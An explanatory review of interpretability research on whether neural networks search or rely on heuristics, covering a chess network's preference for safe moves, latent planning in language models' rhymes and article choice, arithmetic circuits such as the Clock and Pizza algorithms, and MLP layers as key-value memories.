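The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play, and measured this with the handwritten formulas that an old version of Stockfish used to score features such as king safety and threats. Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the moves favoured in early and middle layers tended to create threats and expose the opponent's king. Later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

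The researchers then tried to reverse this preference. They calculated a change in the activations to make the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, and added it to every square after the second-to-last layer. They tuned its strength on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, where the share solved rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had failed before, but failed 129 it had solved. At the same strength, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that were not in the general set. Changes in random directions helped much less.

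This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the mistakes, but the 71.7% probably overstates how often that preference was hiding a solution the network had already worked out. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line starts with a capture, check or sacrifice, so a push towards aggressive moves could help even if the network had not worked out the solution. In the general set, the network solved 34.4% of the puzzles it had not solved at any layer when the same change was made. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether their safety measures were just markers for captures, checks and similar moves, and three of the four worked better than they would have if that were true. They have not traced how the last MLP implements the preference, and they ran the causal tests on only one network, though forgotten puzzles also appeared in the other Leela networks they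 examined.

They also ruled out that the network was doing what its training rewarded. They ran the tree search that produces Leela's training targets on every forgotten puzzle, and it favoured the winning move in 99.4% of them. If these positions had appeared in training, the target would almost always have been the solution. More likely, safe play is a good heuristic in ordinary positions and the network applies it too widely. The full engine can correct the mistake by searching. It found the winning move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles when it could examine 8 positions, and in 99.1% with 2,048.

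### Which circuit decides the move

A network can contain both a circuit that looks ahead and a heuristic that overrides it, so finding the look-ahead circuit does not show which one decides the output. Suppose a coin network has a circuit that searches for the best payment and scores 3+3 highest for a total of 6. A later rule then adds a bonus to any payment that starts with the largest coin, so the network returns 4+1+1. Someone who watched only its answers would conclude that it used the greedy rule, while someone who found the search would expect 3+3.

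Whether Leela's last MLP is part of an optimiser depends on where the search ends. If the search is over possible first moves, the MLP may be adjusting their scores, which would make it a heuristic that performs a step of the search. If the search consists only of the circuits that look ahead, the MLP acts on the search's result and is not part of the search. To choose between these descriptions, researchers would have to work out what the MLP computes and agree that the look-ahead counts as a search.

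The override also complicates Wentworth's plan to retarget a search. If engineers pointed Leela's look-ahead at a different goal, the last layer would still favour safe moves and could override the new solutions, as it overrides some of the present ones. They would have to change the last layer too, or check that the redirected circuit controls the output.

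## Planning ahead inside language models

In chess, looking ahead means representing future moves. A language model could similarly represent future words, even though it writes only one at a time. Its activations might already represent a later word and lead the model to prepare for it, or the model might choose each word just to suit the text so far. Rhyming verse is useful for distinguishing these possibilities because the first line fixes the sound that the second has to end on.

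### Rabbit and habit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, completes a couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected cues about sound and meaning to combine at the end of the second line to produce "rabbit".

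To find these features, the researchers replaced the model's MLP layers with an approximate copy made of 30 million features that are easier to interpret than neurons. They then tested their findings by suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break in the original model, which wrote about "a powerful habit" instead. The words "like a" earlier in the line also disappeared, because the "rabbit" features had been promoting a comparison. Interventions at other positions had no such effect.

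They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light". With "green" injected, the second line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

This is strong evidence that the model can represent a target word and write towards it, but it is less clear how often it does so. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or their tools may have missed the features.

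The evidence that the model searches for its target is much weaker. "Rabbit" and "habit" are candidates, but the experiments did not identify a score for each word or a step that compares the scores. The switch to "habit" doesn't show whether the model compared them, because suppressing "rabbit" removes one candidate and leaves the other. Similarly, if researchers deleted 3+3 from a coin network and it then returned 4+1+1, the network might have compared the two payments, or 4+1+1 might have been a fixed second choice.

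The objective is also hard to locate. The model ended the line with "green", even though it doesn't rhyme with "light". If the model checks that its target rhymes, the check must either happen before the injection or be too weak to override the injected word.

A model can also get a target without searching for one. The word "carrot" and a rhyming sound might retrieve "rabbit" from memory, as in a table lookup. In Demski's terms, the experiments are better evidence of control than of selection, since they show the model steering a single line towards a target rather than trying out several lines. Wentworth's definition of search is broader. A process that accepts many target words and writes a suitable line for each is at least a narrow version of what he described, and injecting "green" is a small example of retargeting it.

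Some newer evidence comes from a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a method that translates activations into ordinary sentences. For a couplet the model completed, the translation described a plan to end with "rabbit". This is weaker evidence than an intervention because the translations can contain false claims and depend on which layer the method reads, as *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* points out. Even an accurate translation that names a target would not explain how the model chose it.

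### "An accountant"

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) proposed two conditions for latent planning, which is planning in a model's activations rather than in its written text. The first is forward planning, in which the model must represent a later word, and that representation must cause the model to produce the word. The second is backward planning, in which the same representation must also cause the model to produce earlier words that prepare for the later one.

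Suppose a model reads "The capital of Texas" and already represents "Austin". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" two words later, the first condition holds. The second probably doesn't, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was. Neither condition requires the model to consider alternatives, so a model could meet both without being an optimiser.

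Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test of planning involves only one word past the next. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" before "accountant". They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All of them usually wrote "a" when "a" was correct. When "an" was correct, the two smallest models always wrote "a", the middle two did better, and only the largest was right more than 80% of the time. The failures don't seem to come from an inability to predict the later word. In a similar test with verbs, smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

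In the largest model, features for "accountant" activated other features that promote "an". Removing the "accountant" features made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the equivalent features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying random features did not help. The effects were much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed, so the planned word seems to act largely through intermediate features.

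One objection is that the model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word. Hanna and Ameisen answered that they also found planning for "is 1", where that explanation is much less plausible.

These results meet both conditions but show little that resembles a search. The circuit represents a noun and uses it to select the matching article, which a stored association between "accountant" and "an" would also achieve. The model scores "a" and "an" as alternatives, but every language model scores all its possible next words, much as an image classifier scores its labels. A search for the noun would need competing nouns and some way to rank them, and the test was not designed to detect either.

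### Couplets in smaller models

Hanna and Ameisen then gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines of couplets. The largest model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, but its circuit mostly differed from Haiku's. The model began the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending made it attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the required sound. It used this mechanism to follow "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

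To test for planning, the researchers weakened the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning. The words before the rhyme often changed too, but they did not clearly lead up to it. When the researchers removed the last word and kept steering towards the new sound, the model was about as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original words as after the changed ones.

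The models showed some signs of shorter plans. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a particular word, such as "night", became active before the model wrote a phrase like "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen used such features to steer the models as the models continued short stories, the larger ones more often built a suitable phrase around the word. But few outputs made sense, contained the word and led up to it suitably.

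Another small model, Gemma-2-2B, completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) looked for features that promoted a later word. Suppressing these features early also had to change the next word and the words in between, and remove the later word. No features met these criteria. Features for the rhyming sound and features for compulsion, which responded to "had to grab", combined only when the model reached the last word. Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find this kind of improvisation in Haiku. It works like a heuristic that adds up clues.

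The same model did seem to plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. A feature promoting "1" was already active when the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

Another of their examples is less convincing. The model wrote a formula containing n + 2, and the researchers traced the plan for the "2" back to a first-layer feature at the word "find", near the start of the prompt. A prompt would normally specify which number to find only after that word. If this one did, the model could not yet have known which formula it needed. Suppressing the feature did change the program, but a feature can influence a later word without being a plan for it.

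### Whether every model plans

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found planning in all 23 models they tested, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations at the end of lines with one rhyme and subtracted the result from the average for lines with another rhyme. Adding a multiple of this difference at a single position should steer a model from the first rhyme to the second. For example, Gemma2 9B originally followed a line ending in "wing" with one ending in "sing". After the researchers steered it towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

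Maar and colleagues used three main measures:

- The first was how often steering produced the new rhyme. In all but the weakest models, the rate was close to the model's ordinary rhyming rate.
- The second tested whether the second line prepared for its ending. The researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply a new last word. It chose the intended rhyme more often than chance in every model, and lines written under steering did about as well as ordinary ones.
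- The third used questions whose answers needed different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". Steering towards a different noun at the end of the question also shifted the choice of article in all 23 models.

Maar and colleagues concluded that planning starts in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. This conflicts less with Hanna and Ameisen's results than it seems, because a model can shift slightly towards "an" and still usually choose "a", passing one test and failing the other. Hanna and Ameisen also found some planning features in models that performed badly. The couplet tests differ too. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering, which could hide a small contribution from the words of the second line. Removing the first line makes such a contribution easier to detect.

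More seriously, steering the last word of the first line may only change the sound that the model reads back later. Similarly, changing the total in a coin network would change the payment, but the total is not a plan. This objection applies less to the question test, because the answer isn't in the prompt.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tried to separate information that a model merely contains from information that it uses. They tested models from three families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Linear probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme, and their advantage over probes at the next word tended to grow with model size. In ordinary text, probes predicted a word eight positions ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies.

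Ma and Rui then used activation patching on two first lines, one ending in "a sudden sense of fright" and the other in "a sudden sense of fear". They copied activations from the second line into a run on the first. When the patch succeeded, the model rhymed with "fear", writing "and hoped that someone would appear". The table gives the share of completions that switched to the new rhyme when Ma and Rui patched every layer at one position.

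| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the line break. The other models also had this information there, but they took the sound from the rhyming word itself. Someone using only a probe would therefore have misunderstood how most of these models rhyme. The experiment used only five pairs of lines, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the rest is large.

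Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads that carry the sound from the last word to the line break. Maar and colleagues had found a similar arrangement in Gemma2 9B, where two heads carried rhyme information into the second line and accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. These heads copy information rather than propose or score endings. Patching a rhyme into the line break also doesn't show whether the model has selected a word or only a sound.

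Size clearly helps, but it isn't enough to predict which mechanism a model will use. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model did not use the line break, while a much smaller Gemma model did. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn because each task needs its own way to prepare for the planned word. A model may therefore learn to plan only after it has exhausted simpler ways to improve its predictions. They expect models to have a piecemeal set of planning abilities, so engineers would have no single planner to retarget.

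### Alternative routes and the depth of planning

Candidates are easier to identify in route-finding than in poetry. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on maps that each had two correct routes and one decoy. They took the model's activations from before it began its answer, compressed them into short codes, and measured how much information the codes contained about each route. With ordinary training, the codes contained 7.6 times as much information about the correct route the model didn't take as about the decoy. On maps with longer routes, the ratio fell to 1.45.

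The activations therefore distinguish an unused good route from a bad one, which is a little like evaluating candidates. But this statistical association doesn't show that the unused route affected the answer or that the model compared the two good routes. The codes for short routes also contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues thought this might mean that the models worked backwards from the goal.

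Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested how many steps ahead models could learn to plan in one forward pass. Several branches of equal length led away from a starting point, and the model had to name the first point on the branch that ended at a given target. The branches looked alike near the start, so local clues did not reveal the answer. Training rewarded only the correct answer.

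A small transformer trained from scratch learned to handle branches three steps long. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after extra training on the task. GPT-5.4, with its written reasoning switched off and a few examples in the prompt, reached seven. These figures are generous because a model passed at a given length if it did reliably better than guessing with at least one of the numbers of branches tested.

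Language models trained directly on problems with six, seven or eight steps did no better than guessing, but models trained on five-step problems could then solve problems with up to eight. The models therefore had enough layers for the longer computation, but training on the longer problems had not produced it. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' point that part of a search algorithm may be no more useful than none. In earlier work, small transformers had handled at least 15 steps when their training included easier problems.

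In the small transformer's successful runs with three or more branches, attention concentrated on the path from the target back to the start. Xu and colleagues call this backtracking, but it may be a direct computation rather than a search, because each point on a branch has only one neighbour nearer the start and a model working backwards never has to choose between options. With two branches, attention showed no such preference. The researchers suggest that the model may follow one branch and pick the other if the first doesn't reach the target. That would be closer to a search, since the model would test a candidate and use the result, but an attention pattern is not enough to confirm it.

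### Models trained to reason

Models trained to reason in writing might also plan further ahead in their activations. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such plans in Qwen3-32B and in a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained with reinforcement learning to reason. They used probes to predict the final answer while the models wrote out their reasoning. When the task was to decide whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a list, the probes' accuracy stayed close to 50%, no better than guessing, until the models had almost finished counting, then rose above 90%.

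On general-knowledge questions, probes could often predict the answer early, but these predictions were usually less accurate than the answers Qwen3-32B gave without written reasoning. The early signal therefore looks more like a first guess than the result of a hidden plan.

The counting result is weaker evidence against planning than it seems, because a model can plan to count a list without knowing what the count will be. The probes' predictions of upcoming words are more relevant. For the smaller model, a probe's top five predictions included the correct word more than half the time for the next two words, but accuracy declined for later words. Probes could predict further ahead only on tasks where the written reasoning followed a regular pattern. The models could still have stored longer plans in a form that the probes did not detect.

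Hanna and Ameisen give a reason why reinforcement learning might eventually produce more planning. During ordinary pre-training, a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" is still given the correct "an" to continue from, so its failure to plan ahead causes only one wrong word. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistakes. Testing this idea would require comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning, using interventions as well as probes.

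## Heuristics and exact formulas in arithmetic

Language models can answer a short problem such as 226 − 68 in one forward pass. Many models write the answer as a single token, the unit of text they produce at each step, so they have no later words to plan for. Researchers also know the right answer to every problem. This makes arithmetic useful for studying circuits that don't search. Researchers have described these circuits both as collections of rough rules and as exact formulas.

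### Rules for ranges, remainders and digits

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four language models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Each problem had two whole numbers from 0 to 300 and one of the four basic operations, with division rounded down. To find each model's arithmetic circuit, the researchers used activation patching on problems the model answered correctly, testing one attention head or MLP layer at a time.

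In Llama3-8B, the first MLP layer adds information about each number, such as whether it is above 100 or ends in 8. A few attention heads then copy this information to the equals sign, where MLP layers in the second half of the network compute the answer. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction or division, but multiplication needs 20. Replacing everything outside the circuit with average activations preserved 96% of the model's performance.

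The later layers needed only about 200 neurons each, or 1.5% of the total. Many of these neurons respond to patterns that a person can recognise. One responds to subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. The researchers defined five types of rule:

| Type of rule | When the neuron responds |
|---|---|
| Range | One of the two numbers, or the answer, lies in a certain interval |
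| Remainder | One of the numbers, or the answer, leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | One of the numbers, or the answer, has certain digits, such as a 1 in the hundreds and a 2 in the units |
| Equal numbers | The two numbers are the same |
| Several results | The answer to a division is one of two to four particular numbers |

Some neurons raise the scores of answers directly. Others respond to only one of the two numbers and mostly pass information to later layers. The researchers labelled a neuron with a rule if at least 60% of the problems that fit the rule were among those that activated the neuron most. By this standard, 91% of the important neurons followed at least one rule. The threshold is fairly generous, and the researchers chose the types of rule by looking at the neurons, so some labels may oversimplify what the neurons do.

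### How four rough rules find 158

None of these rules alone can solve 226 − 68, but several together can. Suppose each of four neurons adds one point to every answer that fits its rule. The first rule below matches the real neuron for 150 to 180, and the other three are invented examples of the same types.

| Rule for the answer | 148 | 153 | 156 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
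| Between 130 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Even | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves 3 when divided by 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Only 158 fits all four rules. If the rule for even numbers failed to respond, 153 and 158 would tie. A real circuit has thousands of neurons that add different amounts, so it can often still give the right answer after a failure like this. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons that followed one rule, accuracy on problems that fitted the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other problems generally fell less.

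They then removed neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage of training they examined, which suggests that the rules did not replace an earlier method.

On average, the problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had more relevant neurons than the problems it got right, but the neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's score. The circuit therefore seems to fail because its rules are unreliable rather than too few.

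The circuit scores every possible answer, as an image classifier scores every label, but it doesn't search, because its neurons never generate a candidate answer and then test it.

The same circuit also seems to handle problems in other formats. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared problems written in symbols, Python code and ordinary sentences. In each of three Llama models, they found a set of neurons that the model used for all three formats. When a model solved a problem in another format but failed on it in symbols, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. However, activations from late layers may simply carry the finished answer, which makes this weaker evidence for a shared circuit.

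The rules explain less about where partial answers come from than about how they combine. For example, a neuron that responds when the answer lies between 150 and 180 already depends on a rough subtraction. Research on smaller networks gives a more exact account of how such calculations might work.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Modular addition is ordinary addition that goes back to zero on reaching a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 + 6 = 2. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small transformer trained on modular addition and concluded that it placed the numbers on a circle and added their angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called this method the Clock algorithm.

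With 12 numbers on the circle, each step is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. A network can do this with coordinates. If the two angles are A and B, the coordinates of the answer are:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 8 and 6 these come to 0.5 and 0.87, the coordinates of 2. The network then scores every number by how closely its position matches this point. The scoring only reads off the result, because the calculation has already determined the point.

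The formulas require the network to multiply one input by the other, which attention can do. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with the attention weights fixed, so attention could only add its inputs. These networks seemed to use a different method, which the researchers called the Pizza algorithm.

The Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For 8 and 6, the midpoint lies inside the circle, towards 7. For 0 and 2, whose sum is also 2, it lies towards 1. Since 1 and 7 are opposite each other, both midpoints are on the same line through the centre. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on that line, and every other answer has its own line, so the lines divide the circle into slices like a pizza. The network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, not which side of the centre it is on, so it can use absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute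 easily, instead of multiplying.

The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The sum of 1 and 7 is 8 and the sum of 2 and 8 is 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. The networks compensated by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle were closer on another. In a network trained on a clock with 59 numbers, keeping only one circle gave 32.8% accuracy and keeping three gave 91.4%.

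The Pizza algorithm should also give a weaker score to a pair whose midpoint is near the centre, but the Clock algorithm should not. In the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

Small changes in the design seemed to determine which algorithm a network learned. Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with attention somewhere between fixed and normal. As attention got closer to normal, the learned algorithm changed quite sharply from Pizza to Clock, and in wider networks this change happened closer to normal attention. Some networks appeared to mix the two. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in circles, so Pizza and Clock were not the only ways to do the task.

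Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later challenged this account in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They re-examined networks from the 2023 study and found that in both types of network, the neurons just after the attention layer received almost the same pattern of inputs, the one expected from the Pizza algorithm. They concluded that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". The original explanation of the Clock network left room for this kind of revision because, as *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out, it described what the MLP layer had to produce but not how.

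Whichever description is right, these networks calculate an answer without comparing candidates. They are also more than heuristics, because the Clock formula is exact for every pair of numbers and the Pizza method becomes reliable with enough circles. A circuit that is not an optimiser is therefore not necessarily a heuristic.

### Trigonometry in language models

Language models may use a similar method for ordinary addition. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent each number as a helix, which combines a line that tracks the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle for 10, for example, 8, 18 and 28 share a position, so that circle records the last digit.

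To test whether the models used the helix, the researchers replaced a number's activations with values calculated from the helix formula. This restored the correct answer almost as well as the original activations did. Removing the helix from the activations did about as much damage as removing the activations entirely.

In GPT-J, a few attention heads copy the helices for the two numbers to the end of the problem. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the network combines the angles using formulas like those in the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate this step, so the evidence for the helix is stronger than for the Clock algorithm. They also acknowledge that this may be only one of several methods the models use, particularly in Llama, where the helix for the sum had less effect.

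### Whether the accounts conflict

Nikankin and colleagues called an earlier account, based on similar wave-like features, "only a partial view". For addition, though, the two accounts seem largely compatible. A neuron that responds to one position on the circle for 5 is active for every fifth number, so it looks like a rule about remainders. A neuron that responds to part of the much slower circle for 100 is active for a long run of neighbouring numbers, so it can look like a rule about a range. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* had already described a similar division, in which slow waves estimate the size of the answer and fast ones determine properties such as whether it is even.

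Naganna and colleagues' neuron labels also fit this explanation. Remainders and many digit patterns recur at regular intervals, as positions on a circle do. Among the shared neurons that Llama-3-8B used for addition, 808 matched a digit pattern in the answer and 596 matched a remainder, compared with 387 that matched a range. Some neurons had more than one label.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that the accounts fit together. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model first computed 6 + 8 = 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary sums, and then converted 14 to February, rather than adding on a circle of 12 months.

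Only 28 neurons did most of the addition in the layer where the two numbers came together. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers.

In questions about hours, one neuron in the group for 5 multiplies two signals. One is strong when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. On its own, this neuron looks like a narrow rule about certain pairs of numbers. Each neuron in the group contributes a vector, and together the vectors point to the correct remainder. For 18 + 4, the groups for 2, 5, 10 and 20 indicated remainders of 0, 2, 2 and 2, all correct for 22.

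So the individual neurons behave like heuristics, while the group carries out a direct computation. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) similarly describes the circuit as several parallel computations that are ambiguous on their own but together determine the answer. When Feucht and colleagues removed only the two neurons in the group for 2, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. Similarly, in the example of 226 − 68, losing the rule for even numbers made 153 a competing answer to 158.

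The accounts don't fit together as well outside addition. The helix described the models' activations less well for some problems involving multiplication and division. Nikankin and colleagues found a subtraction neuron that responds to answers divisible by 8, but 8 is not one of the helix's four periods. The neuron might combine features in a way that nobody has traced, or it might rely on a different mechanism.

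Other models may also add differently. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that a model trained from scratch on addition can use several strategies if it writes each answer as one token, and that the representation it learns depends on the training algorithm. If the answer takes several tokens, the model has to solve modular sums along the way, which leads it to learn circular representations.

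### A bag of heuristics all the way down

The essay *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* proposes that everything a neural network computes can be usefully modelled as a collection of heuristics. It defines a heuristic as a simple, local and interpretable function learned from the training data, such as a logical test, an arithmetic operation or a lookup. In this model, each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers combine their outputs. The author guesses that one forward pass might consist of a thousand to a million heuristics.

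This definition covers much more than rules of thumb. It includes each multiplication in the Clock algorithm and each entry in a stored table of coin payments, so direct computation and memory would both count as bags of heuristics.

A search can also be a bag of heuristics under the essay's definition. The coin optimiser, for example, searches by counting the coins and comparing the counts, which are both simple functions. Evidence for the bag-of-heuristics hypothesis is therefore not evidence that a network doesn't search. The author concedes that language models may search or plan, and suggests that heuristics would then implement the process. The author was also unsure whether the chess network Leela looks ahead in general or has learned patterns that span several moves, but expected heuristics to describe it in either case.

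The main objection to the hypothesis is that a large enough bag of heuristics can reproduce any behaviour, so the hypothesis rules nothing out. The author admits that some versions are unfalsifiable, but replies that the claim about interpretability is easier to test, because it predicts that people will be able to understand the heuristics that make up a network.

A commenter answered that this doesn't follow from the rest of the hypothesis, since a computer isn't easy to understand even though the logic gates it's made of are. The author replied that automated tools would help, that researchers probably wouldn't need to understand so many heuristics at once, and that the bag of heuristics should at least be easier to understand than the original network.

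The commenter suggested limits that would make the hypothesis testable. For example, each heuristic might depend directly on fewer than five others, or the network might use each one in fewer than five ways. The author accepted that the hypothesis did not yet make many concrete predictions and agreed that such limits would strengthen it, but wanted more experiments before choosing any.

The objection seems right for now. The arithmetic research shows what a testable version could look like. Nikankin and colleagues named particular types of rule, and they could have found that few neurons followed them or that removing those neurons made little difference. Even a good result for one task calls for caution, because simple heuristics are easier to find than complex structures. According to the essay, this probably makes heuristics look more common than they are.

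### Different levels of description

Whether a circuit is a heuristic can depend on how much of the network the description covers. In Llama, one neuron may follow a rule about odd and even numbers, while the 28 neurons together perform addition. In the Sokoban network, a single kernel extends a path by only one square, but many kernels together build several paths and select one. It can be correct both to describe the parts as simple rules and to describe the whole as a planner.

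A description can also be more abstract than any one circuit. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks trained on modular addition share one strategy, based on the Chinese remainder theorem, by which certain sets of remainders are enough to identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 9 that is even and leaves 3 when divided by 5. The networks use an approximate version, in which each neuron responds to a looser group of numbers than those that share an exact remainder. The paper compares this strategy to a program that can run as different machine code on different computers. On this view, a Clock circuit and a Pizza circuit could both carry out the same algorithm.

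Researchers still can't choose any description they like, because each one implies predictions about interventions. If Llama's circles represent a sum, altering them to represent a different sum should change the answer to match. For "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should produce June instead of July. When Feucht and colleagues made such changes, the models' answers generally shifted towards the intended month, but the researchers had to make the signals ten times stronger than normal. The circles alone may therefore not control the later layers.

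Classifying individual neurons does not rule out a search, because the comparison may exist only in a larger group of neurons. Engineers who wanted to retarget a search would also have to look for its goal in the larger group.

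## Circuits that store and copy information

A language model has to store some facts in its weights during training, such as which sport George Brett played, because it can't calculate them the way it can calculate 226 − 68. Other information is already in the prompt, and the model only needs to copy it to the right place. Neither retrieving nor copying obviously involves comparing candidates, so circuits that do these jobs are likely counterexamples to the claim that every circuit is an optimiser or part of one.

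### A layer that holds two facts

An MLP layer, which many researchers call a feed-forward layer, can work as a memory. One weight matrix holds a key for each neuron, and the neuron responds when the input matches its key. The next matrix holds a value for each neuron, which the neuron adds to the layer's output in proportion to its response. For an input x, the output is:

Σ ReLU(k<sub>i</sub>·x + b<sub>i</sub>) v<sub>i</sub>

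Here k<sub>i</sub> is the key of neuron i, v<sub>i</sub> is its value, and b<sub>i</sub> is a fixed number that sets how good the match must be.

Suppose a layer has to store that Michael Jordan played basketball and George Brett played baseball. The input has four numbers, which show whether the name contains Michael, George, Jordan and Brett. The two neurons' keys are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), and b is −1 for both. Their values are (1, 0) for basketball and (0, 1) for baseball.

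| Name | Input | Jordan neuron | Brett neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 − 1, so 0 | (1, 0), basketball |
| George Brett | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 − 1, so 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 | (0, 1), baseball |
| Michael Brett | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | (0, 0), no answer |

The neurons measure how well the name matches a key, not how good an answer each sport would be. A search would not help, because the network would need a score to rank baseball above basketball for George Brett, and the only useful score is the stored fact.

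### Keys and values in a trained model

Every MLP layer follows this formula, including the layers that do arithmetic, so the formula alone is not evidence that a layer stores facts. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, therefore examined the keys and values of a trained model. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer language model and collected the 25 passages that activated each key most strongly. Human readers found at least one recurring pattern for every key. The patterns mostly concerned wording in the lower layers, such as passages that ended with "substitutes", and more often concerned a topic in the upper layers, such as television shows.

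Geva and colleagues also converted each value into a prediction of the next word. In the upper layers, the top prediction for up to 3.5% of the values matched the word that followed the key's strongest example, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. In the lower layers, there was almost no agreement.

However, the model used many entries at once. A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it.

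### How a model recalls an athlete's sport

In the 2023 study *Fact Finding*, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to trace the recall of one kind of fact through a model's weights. They gave the language model Pythia 2.8B the names of 1,500 athletes and asked which of three sports each played. Early attention heads combined the first name and surname, and five MLP layers then turned the name into a representation of the sport. With the rest of the early computation removed, those five layers were still 86% accurate.

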